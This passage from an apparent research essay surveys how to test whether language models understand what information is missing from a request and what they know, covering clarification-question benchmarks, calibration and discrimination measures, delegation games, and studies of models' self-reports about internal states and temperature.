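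A model can also ask for clarification every time, which gets a perfect score for recognising missing information if the test contains only incomplete problems.

The wording of a request can also signal that information is missing. People often respond to phrases like "this credit card" or "the usual format" by asking which one the speaker means, so a model can learn to ask when it sees such a phrase without checking whether the conversation has already made the meaning clear.

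Developers may also directly reward models for asking clarification questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that bases rewards on both when a model asks and what it asks. As with any sign that developers train for, this may lower the likelihood ratio, making the questions weaker evidence of understanding, although the training may also teach the ability.

### When a question is worth its cost

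Good judgement about clarification questions includes recognising when not to ask them. Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 because it takes up the user's time. A model that answers at once should choose the likelier reading, which scores 0.7 on average. If it asks which reading the user meant and then answers correctly, it scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so asking is better in this case.

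If the two readings have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, answering immediately is worth 0.95 and asking is still worth 0.9, so the model should answer. The two options are equally good when the more likely reading has a probability of 0.9.

This assumes that the reply settles which reading is right. A stock question that leaves the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3 is worth only 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is worse than not asking. The model also needs a reasonable estimate of the probabilities, which is partly a matter of confidence, covered in the next section. A sound test must therefore include both cases where asking is better and cases where answering is better.

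In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model responds to how much a question burdens the user. They removed information from long tasks and let the model question a user simulated by another model. In some runs, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help. In others, they told it that the user was very busy and to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

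Over 300 runs, Sonnet asked 266 questions of the waiting user and 124 of the busy one. Being able to ask raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 asked of the busy user. We would expect this from a model that keeps its most useful questions when it can't ask them all. The drop in the number of questions is weaker evidence, because the model could have been following an instruction to interrupt less.

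### Pairing incomplete problems with complete ones

A simple test covers both kinds of case by pairing each of 50 complete problems with a version that lacks a necessary fact. The score is the share of incomplete problems on which the model asks a clarifying question, minus the share of complete problems on which it does. A model that always asks scores 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and one that never asks scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that asks on 40 of the incomplete problems and 5 of the complete ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

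The subtraction can reverse the impression a model gives. Li, Wu and Meng let a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, choose between asking for clarification and answering on questions about financial tables. It asked on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, so its score is −0.08. The first rate alone might suggest partial understanding. When a fixed template made the model ask every time, its answers matched the right ones less well than when it answered at once, scoring 0.177 instead of 0.312 on a scale from 0 to 1.

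The complete problems also need to look incomplete. Otherwise, a model can pass by reacting to the wording. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) built a dataset with such controls. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" looks ambiguous but is clear if the user has already said that they work in the Northeast division. "Which one has the best battery life?" is also clear, because the user is asking for a comparison of all the products under discussion.

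The table shows how often each model asked a clarification question when it was given only the conversation. The last two columns give the rate for ambiguous questions minus the rate for each kind of clear question.

| Model | Ambiguous | Plainly clear | Clear but looks ambiguous | Score with plain controls | Score with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 30.0% | 51.9% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
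| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 34.5% | 6.0% | 44.3% | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, trained to ask | 84.5% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.6 Sol does better than the much older GPT-4o with plain controls but worse with look-alikes, because it asks clarification questions about more than half of them. The untrained Granite, a small model from IBM, seems to have some ability when tested with plain controls, but its results with look-alikes show that it mostly reacts to the wording.

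These controls are unusually hard, though. He and colleagues made most of them by having a language model write questions meant to be ambiguous, then keeping the ones that human reviewers judged to be clear. Two annotators who labelled a sample of 80 questions disagreed on 4, all among the 20 look-alikes. Some of the GPT-5.6 Sol questions counted as unnecessary may therefore have been reasonable.

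### Finding the missing fact

Paired problems show whether a model asks at the right time, but not whether it asks for the right thing. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, made that part easy to mark. They treat a problem as a set of quantities, some rules that connect them and a target to work out. The problem is underspecified if the rules and the known values don't determine the target. (An ambiguous request is different, because it has several readings and the model could answer any of them.)

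In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The model chooses from a list of options, such as asking how many eggs she started with, asking how many she ate, or asking nothing. At most one fact is missing from each problem, so there is always a correct choice.

The benchmark covers school maths, logic puzzles and plans for stacking blocks. The best scores among models from 2024 and early 2025 were 94% on maths word problems and 99% on equations, but 50% on logic and 47% on planning.

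Li, Kim and Wang suggest that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to see what is missing from it. Their evidence is that when they kept only the logic problems for which a model could solve at least one completed version, its success at choosing which question to ask hardly changed. But each completed puzzle has a true-or-false answer, which is easy to guess, and the filter kept nearly all of the 1,150 problems, so a change would have been surprising. In planning, where the filter removed many more problems, success usually rose.

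A right choice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a simple search program that works backwards from the target, up to ten steps, scores 99.8% on the logic problems and 93.9% on planning. But someone must first translate the problem into formal rules for the program, and that translation may require most of the understanding. The model can also infer from the list of options that it may need to ask a question, a hint that a real user wouldn't give.

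In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the design to problems with several missing facts. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The models could solve the logic problems when given all the missing facts, which is better evidence that their failures came from not gathering enough information.

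The models almost never judged an incomplete logic problem to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right set of two facts more than 40% of the time, or the right set of three more than 20% of the time. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

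So a model can detect that a problem is missing information without being able to identify what is missing. Consistent with this, models in QuestBench that were better at detecting whether a problem was incomplete were only slightly better at identifying what was missing, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29.

Models that asked a poor first question but a useful second one got enough information nearly as often as those that started well. The bigger problem was that models often stopped asking questions too early.

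The medical problems offer one way to detect a model that runs through a checklist. Whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next, so a good questioner has to adapt to each reply. Models that asked all the necessary questions in the wrong order gave fewer right answers, a problem that counting only the facts collected would not reveal.

### When a model answers anyway

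Models trained to reason at length often don't ask for clarification. Huang, Qin and colleagues took complete maths problems and removed either the goal or a necessary fact. For example, they made two versions of a problem about a bicycle travelling at 20 feet per minute. One had no question, and the other required the speed in different units but didn't state the original speed.

Five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, asked for the missing information about 25% of the time when given only the problem. With an added instruction to ask if necessary, the rate rose to about 50%.

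One explanation is that the models understood more than their behaviour showed. Post-training on maths rewards the right final answer, and practice problems nearly always have one, so a model that asks a clarifying question instead of answering gets no reward. Demski suspected something similar about models that wrote false proofs instead of saying they had no proof.

The results on complete problems support this explanation. Averaged across the models and the two sources of problems, the models asked questions on about 2% of complete problems by default and only about 4% when the prompt invited questions. The paired score roughly doubled, from 0.23 to 0.46. If the instruction had only made the models more eager to ask, questions would have increased by similar amounts on complete and incomplete problems.

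The models' reasoning also provides some evidence. Among the cases where a fact was missing and the model didn't ask for it, the reasoning recognised the need to ask in about 20%. In roughly three quarters of the same cases, the model considered the gap and tried to deal with it without asking, for instance by assuming a value. But the researchers could read the reasoning of only two of the five models, and they used another model to classify it.

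When the goal was missing, the models' reasoning identified the need to ask in at most 5% of the failures. They nearly always invented a goal. Even when explicitly invited to ask, they failed to do so about half the time. Training models to answer is therefore a good explanation for some of the failures, but not obviously for all of them. Before treating a failure to ask as evidence that a model doesn't understand, evaluators should at least repeat the test with permission to ask.

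### Asking during long tasks

In a long task, a model can sometimes find missing information by opening a file or searching a database, so incomplete instructions don't always require a question. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each incomplete task before using it. They classed the missing information as critical if the agents always failed, and as harmless if they always succeeded in the same way. The remaining tasks had mixed results. The final set has 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks.

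MCP-Atlas tests whether models can use software tools. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Success when it couldn't ask | Success when it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

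All five models gained a lot from asking, so each must have asked some useful questions. But GPT-5.2 seems to have asked largely out of habit. It asked in 97% of runs, and the missing information was harmless in 20 of the 100 task versions, so it must have asked in at least about 85% of the runs where it didn't need to. It also gained about half as much per question as the other models. The success rate doesn't reflect this, because asking questions doesn't lower it.

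In runs with at least one question, a model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions 38% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash asked too few 31% of the time. The Gemini figure probably understates the problem because it excludes every run in which Gemini asked nothing.

How often a model asks for clarification can vary greatly with the kind of task. On coding tasks, Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. This may be good judgement, because a programmer can often find a missing detail in the code, and Sonnet had the highest success rate of the four models tested on these tasks when none of them could ask. It may also be a habit learned from training on coding problems with nobody to answer questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and being able to ask raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, which suggests that the models that rarely asked should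 have asked more often.

The way a detail is left out also seems to matter. Using Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than deleting it. The agent often made a confident wrong assumption about what the vague phrase meant, whereas deletion may have made the gap easier to notice.

### Training models to ask

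Researchers can train models to ask clarifying questions more selectively. Li, Wu and Meng gave Qwen2.5-7B separate rewards for when and how it asked. The timing reward was +0.3 if the model asked for clarification of an ambiguous question, and −0.3 if it failed to do so or asked for clarification of a clear one.

The reward for how the model asked depended on how much the user's reply helped. A fixed copy of the model estimated the probability of the right answer with and without the reply, and the reward was based on the logarithm of the ratio of the two. If the reply raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the result before scaling would be ln 3, or about 1.1. If the question was vague and the reply left the probability at 0.2, the result would be ln 1, or 0.

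After this training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones, for a score of 0.61. Without the timing reward, the score was 0.13. That reward relied on labels marking which questions were ambiguous, so the training targeted the same distinction that the test measures. Because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of the model's clarification questions were still unnecessary.

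Imitating good examples may not be enough to teach models to ask clarification questions. The same model had first trained on sample conversations that included such questions, and after that stage it never asked any. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports a similar result for a writing task. Training on example conversations lowered a Qwen model's score from 0.50 to 0.46, whereas reinforcement learning brought it to 0.65.

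The small Granite model that He and colleagues trained to ask clarification questions shows the risk of reading too much into good questions. It has about 3 billion parameters, and 3,509 training examples made it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at telling ambiguous questions from ones that only look ambiguous. Nobody would conclude that it is more intelligent in general. It probably learned how the annotators judged ambiguity, a useful but narrow skill that may involve some real understanding of conversation.

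Transfer to unfamiliar cases would be better evidence of understanding. He and colleagues tested an even weaker Granite model, after the same training, on conversations about banking and telecommunications, two subjects absent from the training set. It still beat the untrained models, so it had learned more than facts about the original subjects. But the new conversations were probably ambiguous in the same way, with a user who could mean any of several things.

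Li, Wu and Meng also tried their model on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, and it asked for clarification on only 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. This shows that it didn't ask about everything, but not that it could find new kinds of gaps. They trained the model again for the other ambiguous datasets. A harder test would be to train a model on unclear references and then give it problems with a missing measurement or goal.

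### Whether the model uses the reply

A model that asks a question because it understands what is missing should also be able to use the reply. The final answer alone is a poor test of this, because the model may guess correctly without using the reply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that, in one medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model got 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete information it started with.

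They therefore score whether the model has collected enough information separately from whether it answers correctly. Suppose a hidden animal must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A model that guesses "turtle" without asking anything may be right, but it doesn't have enough information. A model that learns that the animal has no gills, lays eggs and has no feathers does have enough, even if it then answers "penguin". To make guessing less useful, the researchers run the same problem with each possible answer, so a model that always answers "turtle" is right only a quarter of the time.

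They also gave different models the same finished game of 20 questions and asked each to name the hidden object. Stronger models were right more often. Working out the object from the answers is therefore at least partly a separate ability from asking good questions, and a test that measures only one can miss a failure in the other.

A more direct check would be to reply "2018" in one run and "2019" in another when the model asks which year the user means. A model that uses the reply should give the figure for the year given each time. One that produces the question only as a learned pattern may give the same figure in both runs, or add the two years' figures together.

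The most convincing test would combine this check with paired problems, look-alike controls and a stated penalty for each question. The model would write its own questions instead of choosing from a list, and some of the gaps would be of a kind its training hadn't covered. A model could still pass some parts by habit, but success on all of them would be hard to explain without some understanding of the problems.

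## Reports of confidence and ignorance as a sign of self-knowledge

Whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends partly on how likely it is to be right without asking. A model can also state this likelihood by saying "I'm 80% sure" or "I don't know". Such statements about its own knowledge are called metacognitive reports. If they are accurate, the model tracks which of its answers are reliable, so a user can trust the confident ones and check the rest.

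A model can produce reports of confidence and ignorance by copying the patterns in how people express doubt. The reports look like good evidence of self-knowledge because the model can't have copied the reports themselves, since no writer could have recorded what a future model would know about Bulgarian tax law. But a model that says it isn't sure about medieval harvests may be tracking its own knowledge, or it may have learned that people are rarely sure about them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the view that apparent metacognition is only a by-product of copying such patterns.

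### Stated confidence, token probability and abstention

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". Its stated confidence is what it says when asked how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models choose from ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", while *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100. The model also assigned "Canberra" a probability when it produced the word, and some developers let researchers see that probability. A model can also act on its confidence by abstaining (declining to answer).

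These measures can give different results. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and then state 80% confidence, because people often write "80%" after a sensible answer. It might also never abstain, even when both numbers are low, because its post-training rewarded answering. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

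### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. To calculate calibration error, researchers sort the model's answers into groups with similar confidence. In each group, they find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an expected score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

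Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first gives 70% confidence for every answer. This matches its success rate, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores don't show which answers to check. The second gives 90% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one. Its scores are 10 points too low on the right answers and 10 points too high on the wrong ones, so its calibration error is 0.1, but they discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers.

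| Measure | Always says 70% | Says 90% when right, 10% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.1 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Points when it may abstain | 0 | 70 |

One model can be better calibrated than another yet have less self-knowledge. Anyone could produce good calibration by grading a model on one practice test and telling it to report the percentage it got right as its confidence in every later answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

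The last row gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% sure. If both models follow their stated confidence, the one that always says 70% abstains every time and scores 0, while the other answers exactly the 70 questions it gets right and scores 70. Without points for right answers, a model could get the best possible score by abstaining every time.

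Developers can also reduce calibration error after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's internal scores by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities, which raises or lowers the confidence of every answer. On true-or-false questions, this leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so discrimination doesn't change. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) argues that temperature scaling can't change metacognition, because the model itself stays the same.

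Good discrimination is better evidence of self-knowledge, but it can also result from obvious differences between the questions. If the 70 questions were about capital cities and the other 30 about minor medieval bishops, a model could discriminate perfectly by giving lower confidence to questions that look obscure.

### The "yo be real" test

GPT-3 often answered nonsense seriously. When someone asked which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, it tried to name them. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how Nick Cammarata of OpenAI got better results by adding an introduction to the prompt, which said that the AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples. Cammarata's explanation was that GPT-3 was predicting what an AI character would say, so the prompt had to establish what that character could do.

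A user of the forum LessWrong called rictic later proposed a shorter version of the prompt, which Willison shared in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The prompt seemed to show that GPT-3 could already recognise nonsense and only needed to be given the option of flagging it.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He also noticed that rictic's prompt was flawed because people may say something like "yo be real" when a question makes sense but nobody could be expected to know the answer. His own prompt therefore told GPT-3 to give the answer if it knew it, "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense, with an example of each.

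GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when Davis asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered only seven of the roughly 25 questions, five correctly and two incorrectly. One wrong answer was that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 7 April 2024, just after it correctly gave the same answer for 8 April.

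Some of GPT-3's responses were sensible. It said it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and it answered "yo be real" when asked for the name of Amos's pet lobster. But a question about a prophet's lobster is unusual as well as silly, so both explanations predict that response. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance but was unreliable. He warned that the sample was very small, though he reported every question he tried with the prompt.

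When Davis used rictic's exact prompt to ask GPT-3 some of the same questions, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to those it had earlier answered with "I don't know". Its knowledge was the same both times, so whether it admitted ignorance depended on whether the prompt suggested doing so.

A better test would include both nonsense questions in ordinary wording, such as "Who was king of France in 1995?", and odd but meaningful questions, like the one about the hot dog stand. A model that responded only to unusual wording would get both kinds wrong.

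### Early evidence that models know what they know

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters more systematically. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options. Without the letters, a model that knows the answer may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

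Kadavath and colleagues then had models write their own answers and estimate the probability that each was right. The models could separate their right answers from their wrong ones to a useful degree, and did better when they were first shown several of their other attempts at the same question.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. If a model gets 8 of 20 attempts right, for example, the correct prediction is 0.4. Models trained on trivia could predict, to some extent, which maths and coding problems they would solve, but their predictions on these new subjects were badly calibrated.

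Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. As a partial check, they used two models with similar ability but different training text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. The effect was small, but general difficulty can't explain it, since both models answered the same questions.

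### Comparing the report with an outside predictor

The main alternative explanation for any good confidence report is that it relies only on information in the question. To test this, researchers can compare the model with a predictor given only the question. If the predictor does just as well, the report is no evidence that the model used information about itself.

Moran and Whiting (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a study of 20 models on six benchmarks. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no. For a typical model on each benchmark, they repeated this 20 times and used the share of yeses as its confidence. They compared that confidence with the average judgement of all the models and with the output of simple statistical programs trained to predict the model's success.

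The table gives each predictor's AUROC. The last column is for a program that also counted words such as "maybe", "stuck" and "guess" in the model's reasoning about whether it could answer.

| Benchmark | Model | Model's own judgement | Average of all models | Question only | Question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| Maths | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
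| Mixed subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| Scientific coding | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Olympiad maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The question-only program clearly beat the model's own judgement only in law, where the model did slightly worse than guessing. The program was about level with the model on two benchmarks and worse on the rest. But it used only surface features of the question, so beating it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The average of all 20 models' judgements is a harder comparison, and it predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement did in every row but one, where the two were nearly equal. However, an average of 20 judgements has an advantage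 over any single one, so a model could have some self-knowledge and still not beat the average.

Moran and Whiting therefore also compared models in pairs. When one model reported that it could answer a question and another reported that it couldn't, they checked whether the first did better. It did so only slightly more often than chance, with an average rank correlation of 0.037 on general knowledge. Even that small advantage disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy. Models mostly agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed in how readily they reported being able to answer.

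Maths was an apparent exception, but Moran and Whiting read the reasoning and found that many models trained to reason at length had tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. The confident model had a clear advantage only when just one of the two had this training. Moran and Whiting define metacognition as judging an ability without using it, so they don't count these attempts. A quick attempt may be the best basis for a model's confidence when someone is deciding whether to trust it, but it is better evidence that the model can do maths and check its work than that it can judge in advance what it knows.

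"No signs" is stronger than this evidence supports. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both say yes, so single yes-or-no answers hide differences in confidence. The reasoning program also did better than the model's own judgement in four of the seven rows, so the text the models wrote sometimes contained information that their final yes or no didn't reflect. The program had an unfair advantage, though, because it learned from examples marked right or wrong and the models didn't.

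### Changing what the model knows

Another control is to keep a question's wording the same while changing how likely the model is to answer it correctly. Kadavath and colleagues did this by adding a relevant source to trivia questions and hints to maths problems. The models' predictions of success rose, although they had been trained to make these predictions only on questions without sources or hints. They also responded appropriately to misleading hints. Confidence that depended only on the question's wording wouldn't have changed. But an outsider who could see the source would also expect it to help, so this doesn't establish that the models used information about themselves.

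For a stricter test, researchers could control which facts a model has read. They could invent 200 people, give each a birthplace, and train the model on documents that mention all 200 but state the birthplaces of only a random 100. They would then ask it where each person was born. An outsider who saw only the questions couldn't tell the two groups apart, and all the names would be equally familiar to the model. If the model was more confident about the 100 birthplaces it had read, its confidence would have to depend on its own memory.

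### Rewarding choices instead of statements

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, doesn't ask models to report on themselves. He argues that they have read so much introspective writing that we shouldn't take such reports at face value. Psychologists face a similar problem with animals, which can't report their confidence, so they let an animal skip a trial when it is unsure.

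In his Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the two to get as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes the record of an earlier round, so the model can judge how good the teammate is.

Suppose the model would get 50 of 100 questions right and the teammate gets 60% right on any kind of question. Always delegating gives 60 right answers, and delegating a random half gives 55. A model that knew exactly which questions it could answer would keep those 50 and delegate the rest, of which the teammate would get 30 right, for a total of 80. A total above 60 is evidence that the model can tell which questions to keep.

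Ackerman tested models released from early 2024 to August 2025 on science questions and obscure facts. He first recorded which questions each model got right on its own. He then measured how well these results predicted the model's choices, after controlling for signs of difficulty such as the subject, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many educated people would know the answer.

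Many models showed some ability, and newer ones generally showed more. But the highest correlation between a model's earlier success and its choice to answer was 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This measure is strict because a model may respond sensibly to its own uncertainty and still be wrong about the facts. When Ackerman replaced earlier success with how widely the model spread its token probabilities across the answer options, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

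Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Models often relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several delegated more when a question needed a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Others, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate. A model that can tell which questions it will get right can therefore still score low if it tends to answer instead of delegating.

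Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it answered earlier, without its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. If it can tell what it would have said, it should now choose something else. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told that its answer had been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 50% in the game, it has gained 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, for a score of 0.375.

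Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) improved in a way that Ackerman couldn't attribute to random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise. Other models did well in one game and poorly in the other, so anticipating an answer seems to be a different skill from judging whether it will be right.

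Rewarding a model's choices makes it less useful to imitate a modest tone, but a model could still do well without self-knowledge. For example, its developer could train it on which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Ackerman accepts this possibility but doubts that it explains all the results, because models from several companies succeeded, including on obscure facts that the companies are unlikely to have trained them for.

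### What a stated number measures

Chatbot users usually see a model's statements rather than its choices in a game, so the quality of those statements still matters. Some recent results look very good. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. After errors in the benchmark were corrected, stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement among three further answers to the same question predicted it less well, at 0.765 and 0.790. In four of one model's nine errors, all three further answers supported the mistake.

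Because the models made only nine and eight errors, one more confident mistake could have lowered either AUROC by about 0.1. The high scores also don't show whether the models tracked their own knowledge or the general difficulty of the questions. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask again for confidence in the same answers, the confidence crossed 80% for 4% to 9% of them. A user who trusted only answers above that threshold would have treated those answers differently because of the prompt's wording.

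In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found a more basic problem with numeric reports, although they studied ratings of mood and attention rather than confidence. In eight small open models, they identified patterns of internal activity associated with being happy, interested, focused or impulsive. They measured each pattern during conversations, then asked the model to rate the matching state from 0 to 9 and measured the pattern again as the model began to answer.

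Asking the question changed the patterns a great deal, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply changed them just as much. The ratings mostly followed the patterns measured after the question. Among cases with a clear positive relationship, the pattern explained about 14% of the variation in ratings when measured after the question, but only 2% when measured before it.

The ratings did depend on these patterns, since strengthening or weakening a pattern usually moved the matching rating in the expected direction. But a rating was most closely related to its own pattern in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and a model's rating of its own state was also closely related to its rating of the user's state. Larger models weren't consistently better on the main measures, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, and none of the models could reason before giving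 a number.

This doesn't show that confidence ratings have the same faults. Unlike a mood rating, a confidence rating can be checked against whether the answer was right. But researchers could use the same design by recording a model's token probabilities before they ask how sure it is. If its stated confidence reflected something that arose only after they asked, it would be a poor guide to how sure the model was when it answered.

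### Whether learned calibration is the real ability

Developers can train a model to give better confidence reports by rewarding high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. People disagree about whether this teaches self-knowledge or only the appearance of it.

The best argument that this self-knowledge is fake is that a model can earn the reward by learning its own track record. It might learn, for example, that it usually gets long multiplications wrong and capital cities right. Anyone with the same record could make the same predictions. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that most calibration training uses correctness as its target, which outsiders can observe, rather than anything inside the model. Good reports after such training are therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge, by the earlier argument about likelihood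 ratios.

The best argument for counting confidence reports learned from feedback as real self-knowledge is that feedback could teach something pretraining leaves out. When "I don't know" appears in the training text, it describes the writer's ignorance, not the model's, so a model that only imitates text has little reason to match such statements to its own knowledge. Feedback on its own answers could give it one, much as a weather forecaster learns what "70%" should mean by seeing how often it rains. Also, if a model had no internal difference between a remembered birthplace and a guessed one, no reward could teach it to tell them apart when the questions look alike.

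The second argument is more convincing for discrimination than for calibration. Training can teach a model to say "70%" every time without any self-knowledge, but a model can learn to distinguish birthplaces it has read about from those it hasn't only if something in the model differs between the two groups.

Training can also keep a model from admitting ignorance, much as it can keep one from asking clarifying questions. Moran and Whiting note that when expressing doubt and answering wrongly both earn no credit, guessing can only raise the score. A model trained this way may have a useful sense of what it knows but never show it.

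A developer could test what a model learned from calibration training by changing the model's knowledge afterwards. Suppose the model has learned to report low confidence in chemistry, and the developer then teaches it chemistry without giving it any feedback on its confidence. If its confidence rises on the questions it can now answer and stays low on similar ones it still gets wrong, its reports depend on its current knowledge. If its confidence stays low until the developer grades more of its answers, it has only learned how well it used to do in chemistry.

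## Reports about internal states as a sign of self-inspection

A model's account of the processing behind an answer is harder to check than its confidence report, which anyone can compare with the answer. The model might produce the account by inspecting its internal states or by imitating how people write about their own thoughts.

### A poem and a temperature setting

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They apply this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

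Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done. Some of the other steps might loosely match real processes in the model. Thinking about what elephants are like, for example, could correspond to activity in its early layers. But Comșa and Shanahan don't accept the report as introspection, because by far the most likely explanation is that Gemini was imitating how people describe writing a poem.

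The example they do accept involves temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. As in temperature scaling, the software divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. It then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. If the next token is "grey" with probability 80% and "purple" with probability 20% at a temperature of 1, the probability of "purple" falls to about 6% at 0.5 and rises to about 28% at 1.5.

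The user chooses the temperature and the model doesn't see the number, so it can't have learned the answer in training. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then set the temperature to 0.5, told Gemini that it had one, and asked whether it was high or low. Gemini answered that it was relatively low, because its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative. At 1.5, the same prompt produced odd, rambling text and no accurate estimate.

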